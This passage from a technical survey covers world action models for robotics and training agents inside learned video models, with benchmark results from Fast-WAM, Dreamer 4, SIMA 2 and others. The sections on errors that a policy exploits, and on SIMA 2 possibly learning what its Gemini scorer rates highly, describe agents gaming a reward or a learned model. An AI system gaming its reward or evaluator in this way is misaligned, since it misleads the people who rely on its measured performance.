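Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. They trained two versions of the Fast-WAM design with the same generator, demonstrations and training budget, changing only the mask. In one version, the action network could access the future tokens, which are the input positions for patches of the coming frames. These tokens start as noise, which the generator removes over ten steps. In the other version, the action network could not access them, and the policy left them out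 at run time.

The team tested both versions in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, and again after training on 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50. To test performance on new tasks, they withheld each of LIBERO's four task groups in turn, and either gave the policy no data on the withheld tasks or trained its video part on recordings of them without actions.

| Test | With access to future tokens | Without access |
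|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed scenes | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

Training on unlabelled video of the new tasks raised the score by 64 points for the version whose action network had access to the future tokens, and by 4 points for the version without access. This is probably because the video taught both generators what doing the new tasks looks like, but only the first action network could use that knowledge. It had learned on other tasks to infer movements from the future tokens, so it could do the same on the new ones. The second had learned to predict movements directly from the current frame and the instruction, and its training had not covered the new instructions.

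These results are compatible with Fast-WAM's. After 50 demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate, a policy can work out the next movement from the current frame, so features about the future add little. In a changed scene, working from the current frame alone is less reliable, but the generator may still predict where the bowl should go. Fast-WAM's lack of future features may also explain part of its weak result in changed scenes in the OpenWAM comparison.

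### One pass over pure noise

To test how clear the predicted future has to be, Zhou and colleagues stopped the generator early in the version with access. In the extreme case, the generator ran only once, on future tokens that were still pure noise, and the action network used the activations from that pass throughout. On one of the four LIBERO groups, this beat the version without access by 26.4 points in changed scenes, 8.2 with few demonstrations, 13.4 on new tasks without data and 89.8 on new tasks with video. Running the other nine passes slightly lowered the score in changed scenes and raised no other score by more than 1.8 points.

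The generator starts from noise, which contains no information about the future, so it has to infer what belongs in each part of the coming frames from the current frame and the instruction. On the first pass, its best estimate is an average of the possible futures, like the blurred ball in the earlier example. The activations that produce this average can already indicate roughly where the gripper and the cup will go. The action network evidently doesn't need the detail that later passes add.

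Extra places for computation alone were not enough. When the team trained versions with zeros or learned vectors instead of noise, success on new tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. They attribute the drop to pre-training, in which the generator had learned to process noisy video but never zeros. The drop is indirect evidence that the pretrained weights matter.

Simple-WAM builds on these findings. It always leaves the future tokens as noise at run time, and half of its training examples use pure noise. Each prediction takes 75 milliseconds, compared with 287 for the version that removes the noise and 62 for the one without future tokens. In changed scenes it succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, 12 percentage points more than the version that generates the whole future. Other 2026 designs also avoid generating finished frames. *IronMan* (2026) compresses the features from one noisy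 pass into a small set of tokens for the policy, and *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) predicts a sequence of latent actions instead of frames.

Training to generate pictures produced features that a robot could use, but the finished pixels added almost nothing. The second finding fits LeCun's view that an agent doesn't need finished pixels to choose a movement.

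Most of this evidence comes from simulation, and the video of new tasks showed the same simulated robot in the same kind of scene. Without that video, even Simple-WAM succeeded in only 10.1% of attempts on new LIBERO tasks. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a task from video of its own robot, which is much easier than learning from internet video.

The team also ran a smaller test on a real two-armed robot, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. In changed scenes, Simple-WAM scored 69.2%, the version that generates the future 68.3%, and the version without access 25.2%. After training on unlabelled video of one new task, storing objects in a given order, the three versions scored 87.8%, 68.9% and 10.0% respectively. The robot had already learned to store blocks and to move objects in order. Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not hold for larger generators or for policies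 with earlier robot training.

### Demonstrations with several possible futures

Running the video model once on noise should work best when the average of the possible futures is a good guide for the robot. That is more likely with LIBERO, where demonstrations of a task resemble one another, than with DROID, whose recordings come from many operators in 564 scenes. One operator may pick up a cup by the handle and another by the rim, and a robot can't use the average of the two grasps.

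In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained policies on DROID and tested them in unfamiliar places. In simulation, a policy that generated the future before acting succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, while one with Fast-WAM's design succeeded in 9.2%. On a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks, they succeeded in 80.0% and 13.3%. In a task with three blocks, Fast-WAM put at least one in a bowl in 80% of attempts but never placed all three. The policies also differed in training, since only the first kept its generator frozen while learning actions, but Fast-WAM did even worse when trained that way.

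Training on one pass over random noise, much as Simple-WAM does, fitted the DROID demonstrations poorly. Letting the generator finish the video from that noise hardly helped, because random noise may lead to a different future from the recorded one. For example, if it leads to a grasp by the rim but the operator took the handle, the action network has to learn the handle movement from features of the wrong grasp.

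Kapoor and colleagues solved this by also training the generator to run backwards, so that it can find the noise that leads to each recorded future. The action network learns from the features that the generator produces in one forward pass from that noise. The generator also learns to go from noise to video in a single step, so that one pass predicts a particular future instead of an average. At run time, the policy starts from random noise and needs only one pass.

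This policy, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of attempts in simulation. A version with a faster action network succeeded in 85.0% on the real arm. Its predictions take about a sixth of the time needed by policies that generate the future first. On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, ordinary random noise worked as well as the new method. A policy therefore seems to need features that pick out one course of events when its demonstrations vary, but it still doesn't need the finished frames.

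### The order of future events

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same division between familiar and changed conditions. It compared two pairs of designs, and in each pair only one design gave the action network access to the generated future. Access raised success by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus, which tests changed conditions, but lowered it by 2.3 and 4.0 points on RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid did familiar tabletop tasks.

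Tang and colleagues then disturbed the predicted future while the policies were running. Mixing it with up to 50% noise changed the actions by less than 1% and hardly affected success. Swapping its earlier and later halves changed the actions by 13–14% on LIBERO-Plus and reduced success by 24–32 points. They conclude that policies rely on the order of events rather than their exact content.

The two disturbances aren't equally severe, though. With 50% noise, the network can still use much of the original content, but its training included no reversed futures. The experiment does show that the policies use the predicted future at run time and that a rough version is enough.

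### Which prediction helps during training

Whether the video loss helps also depends on the policy. On RoboCasa-GR1, Tang and colleagues found that every loss they added to imitation made the results worse. On LIBERO-Plus, adding the video loss raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%, and by 13.3 points when the camera moved. Fast-WAM, by contrast, benefited even on familiar tasks. One possible reason is that Fast-WAM starts from a video generator, and continued video training may keep it from losing what it already learned.

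Besides latent actions, Shen and colleagues tested future images as a training target. Their policy starts from a vision-language model, not a video generator. For this test, they trained the policy to predict the encoded camera image eight steps ahead, instead of actions, in half of the training examples. At run time it predicted only actions. The table shows the results for three encoders. CALVIN is scored by completed runs of five instructions.

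| What the policy learned to predict | LIBERO | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 96.5 | 70.3 |
| Actions and DINOv3 features | 97.3 | 75.1 |
| Actions and V-JEPA 2 features | 98.0 | 76.0 |
| Actions and Wan2.2's latent code | 98.2 | 70.5 |

Predicting the future can thus replace half of the action examples without harming the policy, and sometimes clearly improves it. Wan2.2's code, which has to preserve the picture, did best on LIBERO but brought no real gain on CALVIN. But when only a quarter of the examples trained the policy on actions, every version did worse on LIBERO than a matching version trained entirely on actions.

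This policy received the recorded actions while predicting the future, so it was learning what particular movements do. Most world action models lack this information because their video part receives either noisy actions or none. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with OneWM, a policy built on Wan2.2. In 15% of its training examples, the network received all the recorded actions and predicted the resulting video. In another 25%, it received the first part of the actions and predicted the rest along with the video. The remaining 60% were ordinary joint prediction.

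OneWM succeeded in 59.3% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 53.4% for a version whose video part never received actions. On RoboCasa365, a large set of household tasks, the rates were 36.7% and 28.3%. OneWM chooses its actions from the current frame alone, so these gains come from training. Raising the share of examples with recorded actions from 40% to 70% cut success on LIBERO-Plus to 38.0%, because the policy then had too little practice at producing actions from nothing. Learning to act also slightly improved video prediction, raising the peak signal-to-noise ratio about half a decibel above that of a model trained only to predict the effects of actions.

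Tang and colleagues found only a marginal gain from predicting the effects of known actions, though this was more useful late in training. When they added this loss and an inverse dynamics loss for the last 20% of training, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 81.2% to 83.2%. Yeom and colleagues trained video encoders further and found that actions became much easier to recover when the training paired each change in the image with the correct action. Training on next-state prediction in general did not explain the gain. All these methods need recorded actions.

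### A video model as a teacher

A policy can also learn from a video model and then run without it. In *W2A*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) first adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 generator to robot video. They then trained a small action network from scratch, with an extra loss that penalized mismatch with the generator's internal features. At run time they discarded the generator, which cut the time per prediction to 55 milliseconds, about 21 times faster than a policy that keeps its video model.

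The team also replaced the generator's features with other signals for the network to match.

| Signal to match during training | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Generator's features for the coming frames | 95.9 |
| Ordinary image features of the coming frames | 87.8 |
| Generator's features for the current frame | 86.7 |
| None | 84.4 |
| Ordinary image features of the current frame | 82.2 |
| Generator's features in shuffled order | 78.2 |
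| Random numbers | 69.2 |

The benefit came from combining the generator's own features with information about the future. Results from a probe were consistent with this. Its error in predicting where the gripper and object would be in the image ten steps later was 13.1 pixels with the teacher and 23.8 without. For their current positions, the error was 5.9 pixels with the teacher and 6.4 without. The small network had evidently learned to compute some information about the future from the current frame.

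LIBERO's familiar tasks are an easy test for this approach, because Fast-WAM also needed no future features at run time on them. In CALVIN's unfamiliar test environment, W2A completed 4.30 of five instructions on average, close to the 4.33 of Video Prediction Policy, which keeps its generator. But Zhang and colleagues expect that removing the video model may make a policy less robust to large changes and unfamiliar objects.

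### Where the useful information sits

W2A learned best from the generator's middle layers and worst from layers near the end. This fits evidence from visual puzzles that a generator's middle layers help determine the answer. Wang and colleagues also found that the early layers concentrate on the background. The last layers may be too specialised in reconstructing the video, a problem that Pixio's designers encountered with still images. A policy that takes its features from the middle layers can avoid some of the capacity that the generator devotes to appearance.

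The information is also concentrated in parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues measured where W2A's features resembled the generator's, and found the similarity 3.9 times as concentrated on the relevant objects as it would be if spread evenly. Without the teacher, it was no more concentrated than chance. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) found that when a network infers latent actions with a video transformer, the network's attention often falls on moving agents, the objects they handle, and the area around the hand or gripper. Attention maps show where a network gets its information, but not whether it uses that information correctly.

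*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) examines why these policies fail when conditions change. The team recorded activations from three world action models in normal scenes and in scenes with a moved camera, a different starting position for the gripper, or image noise. In two of the models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, a linear boundary could often separate normal from altered scenes, even after the team reduced the activations to three numbers. Pushing the activations back towards their normal values while the policy ran made both models more robust without retraining. The activations of these policies therefore carry information about changes such as a moved camera, but the same changes also disturb the activations the policies use to act.

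The same method found almost no separation in LingBot-VA, even though moving the camera had sharply reduced its success on RoboTwin. Its activations may encode the change in a more complicated form than a linear boundary can detect. Hong and colleagues conclude that how a policy represents such changes depends on its architecture, so findings about one world action model's internal representations may not apply to another.

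## Training and planning inside a video model

World action models use a video model as part of the policy. A video model can also replace the real environment, so that an agent practises or tests plans in generated video before it acts. Real practice is slow, and a half-trained robot can break things. Ordinary physics simulators avoid the damage, but engineers have to build each object for them, and they simulate soft materials such as cloth badly. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes video models as a way around both problems, though they still generate physically impossible events.

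### Learning and searching in generated video

An agent can learn inside a video model through reinforcement learning:

1. The video model receives a few recorded frames as a starting point.
2. The policy chooses an action, such as moving the gripper 2 cm to the left.
3. The video model generates the frame that would follow.
4. A reward model estimates how good the result is, for instance whether the cup has left the table.
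5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the training software makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and less probable if it led to less.

The total reward from time $t$ usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that takes 20 actions per second. Its discount factor is $\gamma=0.997$, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 55% of its value and one a minute away for 3%. The generated clips can be short because a separate output of the network estimates the rewards that would follow after each clip ends.

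The other method is to search over action sequences, as V-JEPA 2's robot planner did with predicted features. With a video model, the planner generates video of each sequence's result and uses a scoring function to pick the best. Search has to run the video model before every decision, whereas a policy trained inside the model can act without it.

### Errors that accumulate

Both methods feed the model's own predictions back into it. If each generated step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors at different steps are independent, a 100-step rollout has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. At Dreamer 4's speed, 100 steps is five seconds of play. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft. For half of all rollouts that long to be free of errors, each step would need a 99.997% chance of being correct.

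Real errors aren't independent. A frame with a slightly misshapen gripper is unlike anything in the training video, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. But many errors, such as a cloud of the wrong shape, don't matter.

Hafner and colleagues reduced this accumulation of errors in two ways. They added a little noise to the earlier frames given to the model, so that small flaws in its own output would do less harm. They also trained the network to predict the clean frame instead of the usual flow-matching target, the difference between noise and clean frame. In 20-second videos, the second change and the matching change to the loss lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

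### Errors that a policy exploits

Training a policy in a model also changes which of the model's errors matter, because training reinforces whatever earns reward in the model. Suppose that closing the gripper around a cup lifts it in 60% of attempts, both in the model and in reality. Closing the gripper 3 cm short of the cup never works in reality, but the model shows the cup jumping into the gripper 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning in this model will teach the robot to close its gripper short of the cup, raising its success rate in the model from 60% to 90% while its real success rate falls to zero.

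Planning by search has the same problem, even when the model's errors are random. If a planner compares ten equally good plans using estimates with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points, the plan it picks will look, on average, about 15 points better than it is. With 100 plans, the overestimate grows to about 25 points.

Dreamer 4 has several protections against this. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates recorded players, whose actions the model has the most experience of predicting. The part of the network that predicts frames also doesn't receive the current task as input. If it did, it could learn that diamonds tend to appear when a player is looking for them, much as a model of dashcam footage could learn that braking turns traffic lights red. For a similar reason, the team trained this part on an ordinary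 sample of play, without the extra clips of successful attempts. However, the penalty also prevents the policy from discovering a way to do the task that is very different from recorded behaviour.

### Accurate pictures and good decisions

Researchers call the gap between what a model is trained to do and what an agent needs from it objective mismatch. Suppose a robot is considering pushing a glass that covers 1% of the picture. One model predicts everything except the glass perfectly, but shows the glass staying on the table when it would fall. If each wrong pixel is off by 1, the model's mean squared error is 0.01. A second model shows the glass falling but gets the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.2, for an error of 0.04. The first model has a quarter of the second's error, but a robot that relies on it will break the glass.

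The value-equivalence principle states what a model has to get right for decisions. Let $p$ be the real environment, $\hat p$ the model, $s'$ the next state and $V(s')$ the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. The model is good enough if, for every state and action that matter,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The predicted states can be wrong as long as their expected value is right. A model for the robot above could leave out the wallpaper and treat all the places where the glass is safe as a single state.

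DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known example. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching in a model that it had learned without access to the rules. The model predicted only the rewards, position values and promising moves that the search used, and it was not trained to reconstruct the board or the screen. Zidan and colleagues count MuZero among the field's milestones because it achieved superhuman results with such a model.

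Most video comes without the rewards that MuZero's approach needs, and even when rewards are available, they can be too rare to teach a network much. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested this with Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, by training its internal features either only to reconstruct observations or only to predict rewards and values. Dreamer 3 depended mostly on reconstruction. Reconstruction therefore has an advantage that value equivalence doesn't account for, because it gives the network something to learn from in every frame. Dreamer 3 was also the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings, though it needed 100 million steps of play in the real game.

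### Minecraft from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 had no access to the real Minecraft game during training. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of recorded play, with mouse and keyboard actions, from players OpenAI had paid for its own Minecraft project. A two-billion-parameter network first learned to compress the frames into codes and to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. Only the last stage used reinforcement learning, which took place in generated video.

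The team tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world, and compared it with three agents that only imitated players. One had no pre-training, one started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one was Dreamer 4 before it practised in generated video. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained a given item.

| Item | No pre-training | Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before practice | Dreamer 4 |
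|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Practice in the model helped most with the later items. It raised the success rate for getting an iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent found a diamond in only seven games, but none of the other agents found any.

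Learning to predict video raised success on the iron pickaxe task from 0.6% to 16.9%, a larger gain than practice produced. This is good evidence that an agent can reuse what it learns from predicting video, with two qualifications. First, the video came from the game the agent had to play, while Gemma 3 had learned from general data. Second, the video model trained on all the recordings, while the other two agents trained only on parts where a player completed one of the tasks.

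The agent also received a hand-written list of steps, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. A version that could predict video but had no tasks to follow made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.997$, a reward 20 minutes away has practically no weight, so the agent could hardly have worked out the order of these steps from a reward for diamonds alone.

The team tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add a large structure that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis having learned the game's rules poorly. One would also expect this error from a model that has learned what players usually do next instead of what a single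 action causes.

### How few action labels Dreamer 4 needed

Hafner and colleagues also trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They measured how closely the generated frames matched the real ones over the next 16 steps, on a scale from 0% for a model that never received actions to 100% for one that received them all. A model given 10 hours of actions scored 53% by peak signal-to-noise ratio and 75% by a measure of structural similarity. One given 100 hours, about 4% of the total, scored 85% and 100%.

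In another test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It then scored 76% and 80% in the Nether and the End, two regions with very different scenery that it had seen only in video without actions.

These results support the premise that engineers can link video to actions using little action data, but the conditions were favourable. All the video showed one game, with one set of controls and a first-person view, so the model didn't have to relate different bodies. The sixteen steps last only 0.8 seconds. The measures also compare pictures, and because of objective mismatch, good scores on them may not lead to good decisions. The team did not report how well an agent performs after practising in a model trained with 100 hours of actions.

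A model for a robot might need more varied data. Hafner and colleagues trained one on 180 hours of robot recordings that included both failures and successes. People could then steer the imagined robot to flip over a bowl or move a towel, and the objects responded plausibly. This demonstrated the model, not a policy on a real arm.

### Generated worlds for agents

Dreamer 4 learned a single game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new environment from a description, so an agent could in principle practise anywhere. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) responds to a user's movements at 24 frames per second. Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and it can restore a place that went out of view up to a minute earlier. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so if a player hides something in a chest and returns after 15 seconds, the model has to generate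 the contents with no record of what was put there.

Agents can do little in Genie 3 besides move around. Their actions control the camera, and they have a single general-purpose button for interacting with objects, so an agent can't learn to hold a cup there.

*SIMA 2* (2025) reports what Google DeepMind calls the first preliminary example of an agent learning in such a model. SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini that plays games with a keyboard and mouse. It tried tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on these attempts and their scores. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes not used in training, such as walking to a red mushroom.

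The improvement in unfamiliar landscapes suggests that SIMA 2 learned more than the details of particular scenes. However, the tasks mainly involved navigation, and a Gemini-based model supplied the scores in both training and testing. SIMA 2 may therefore have learned behaviour that this model scores highly, as well as getting better at tasks such as finding mushrooms. Most of its general knowledge came from a language model, and the video model only provided environments to practise in.

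*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, and warns that objects can still change or disappear, especially in longer sessions.

The page also shows an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the video runs. This could produce varied footage of robots at work, but it is a poor test of the plan because, as in FlipTest, a caption that states the outcome, such as the gripper lifting the cup, may make the video show a successful lift even if the plan would not work.

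### Which video models help a planner

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different video models help an agent that searches over plans. In simulated buildings, the agent had to identify a partly hidden object or find the place where a photograph was taken. In a simulated workshop, it had to move objects with a robot arm. A vision-language model proposed the plans. The team tested video generators as they were and after adapting them on recordings of actions and their results. The table shows success rates for some of these generators.

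| Video model | Recognising objects | Finding a place | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| The same, adapted | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 58.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| The same, adapted | 62.6 | 45.1 | not given |
| Runway Gen-4 | 64.8 | not given | not given |

Every video model in the table helped the agent look around. With the robot arm, the generators did not help before adaptation, and afterwards the best one raised the success rate by only two percentage points, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact and the movement of the arm are harder to predict than a change of view. Adding the adapted Stable Video Diffusion to a weaker policy helped much more, raising its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. A video model may therefore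 correct a policy's bad proposals without improving on its good ones.

The team found that visually attractive videos did not guarantee success, while controllability, which they define as agreement between the intended action and the predicted motion, correlated with it. They measured controllability by how closely the predicted view resembled the view the agent got after acting, and visual quality with models trained to predict which pictures people like. Accurate prediction therefore matters more than visual appeal, and this finding is not evidence against pixel prediction itself.

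Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more recordings with actions help more than a better generator. Increasing these recordings from 400 to 80,000 raised Wan2.1's success in recognising objects from 60.3% to 63.3%. After adaptation, the small Stable Video Diffusion beat the much larger, unadapted Wan2.1. But Runway Gen-4, a commercial generator given only text instructions and no adaptation, did best, so a better generator can sometimes make up for missing action data.

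Success with the adapted Stable Video Diffusion also rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the agent went from simulating about 3 futures per attempt to 11. Overestimating the best plan evidently did little harm with so few candidates, all from a sensible proposer.

*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar gap between visual quality and usefulness. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but only a limited advantage on robot-specific measures, where models made for robotics did better. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that visual plausibility is a weak guide to a model's usefulness for control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a stricter test, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the actions from a generated video and checks whether a robot can carry them out.

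### Synthetic robot data

A video model can also generate demonstrations for a robot to imitate. NVIDIA's DreamGen, from 2025, adapts a video generator to a particular robot, then uses a picture of a scene and an instruction to generate a video of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model or a latent action model infers the actions, and a policy trains on the videos and actions together. NVIDIA reported that a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours this way, although people had operated it only to pick up objects and put them down.

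UniPi ran the same kind of system while the robot was acting, but DreamGen runs it beforehand, so the generator can be slow and engineers can discard bad videos. They can easily spot a cup that jumps into the gripper, but a grip that is slightly too weak looks the same as a good one. Mei and colleagues add that generated videos of failures could teach a robot to recover from mistakes, which human demonstrations rarely show.

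### Testing robot policies in generated video

Evaluating a finished policy in a video model is easier than training one there, because a finished policy doesn't adapt to the model's mistakes. The policy receives generated camera images and outputs actions, and the model generates what the robot would see next. Engineers then compare the policy's success rate in the model with its success rate on a real robot.

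*ProWorld* (2026) compared robot policies' success rates inside its video model with their real success rates, for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, another model of robot video. ProWorld's model generates several camera views and uses feedback about the robot's own position. Many of the tasks last more than half a minute, so the model has to keep the scene coherent over hundreds of frames.

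With only 12 points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. Part of the correlation may also come from differences between tasks. A model that shows success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones would produce a high correlation even if its predictions couldn't be used to identify the better of two policies on the same task.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the rates are equal. Let $x$ be the real success rate in per cent and $y$ the rate in the model. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

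$$y=0.82x+10.53$$

According to this line, a policy that always fails in reality would seem to succeed 11% of the time, and one that always succeeds would seem to do so 93% of the time. The first figure was 18% before the team added recordings of failed attempts to the training data. The correlation was already 0.93 by then, so the recordings mainly reduced how much the model overestimated the success of bad policies. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, and a model trained on few examples of a failure, such as a cup slipping, is unlikely to predict it.

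Exploitation of the model's mistakes can return if engineers use the model to choose between policies. If they test 100 versions of a policy in the model and keep the highest-scoring one, they will tend to pick a version that benefits from those mistakes, so they still need to test it on the real robot.
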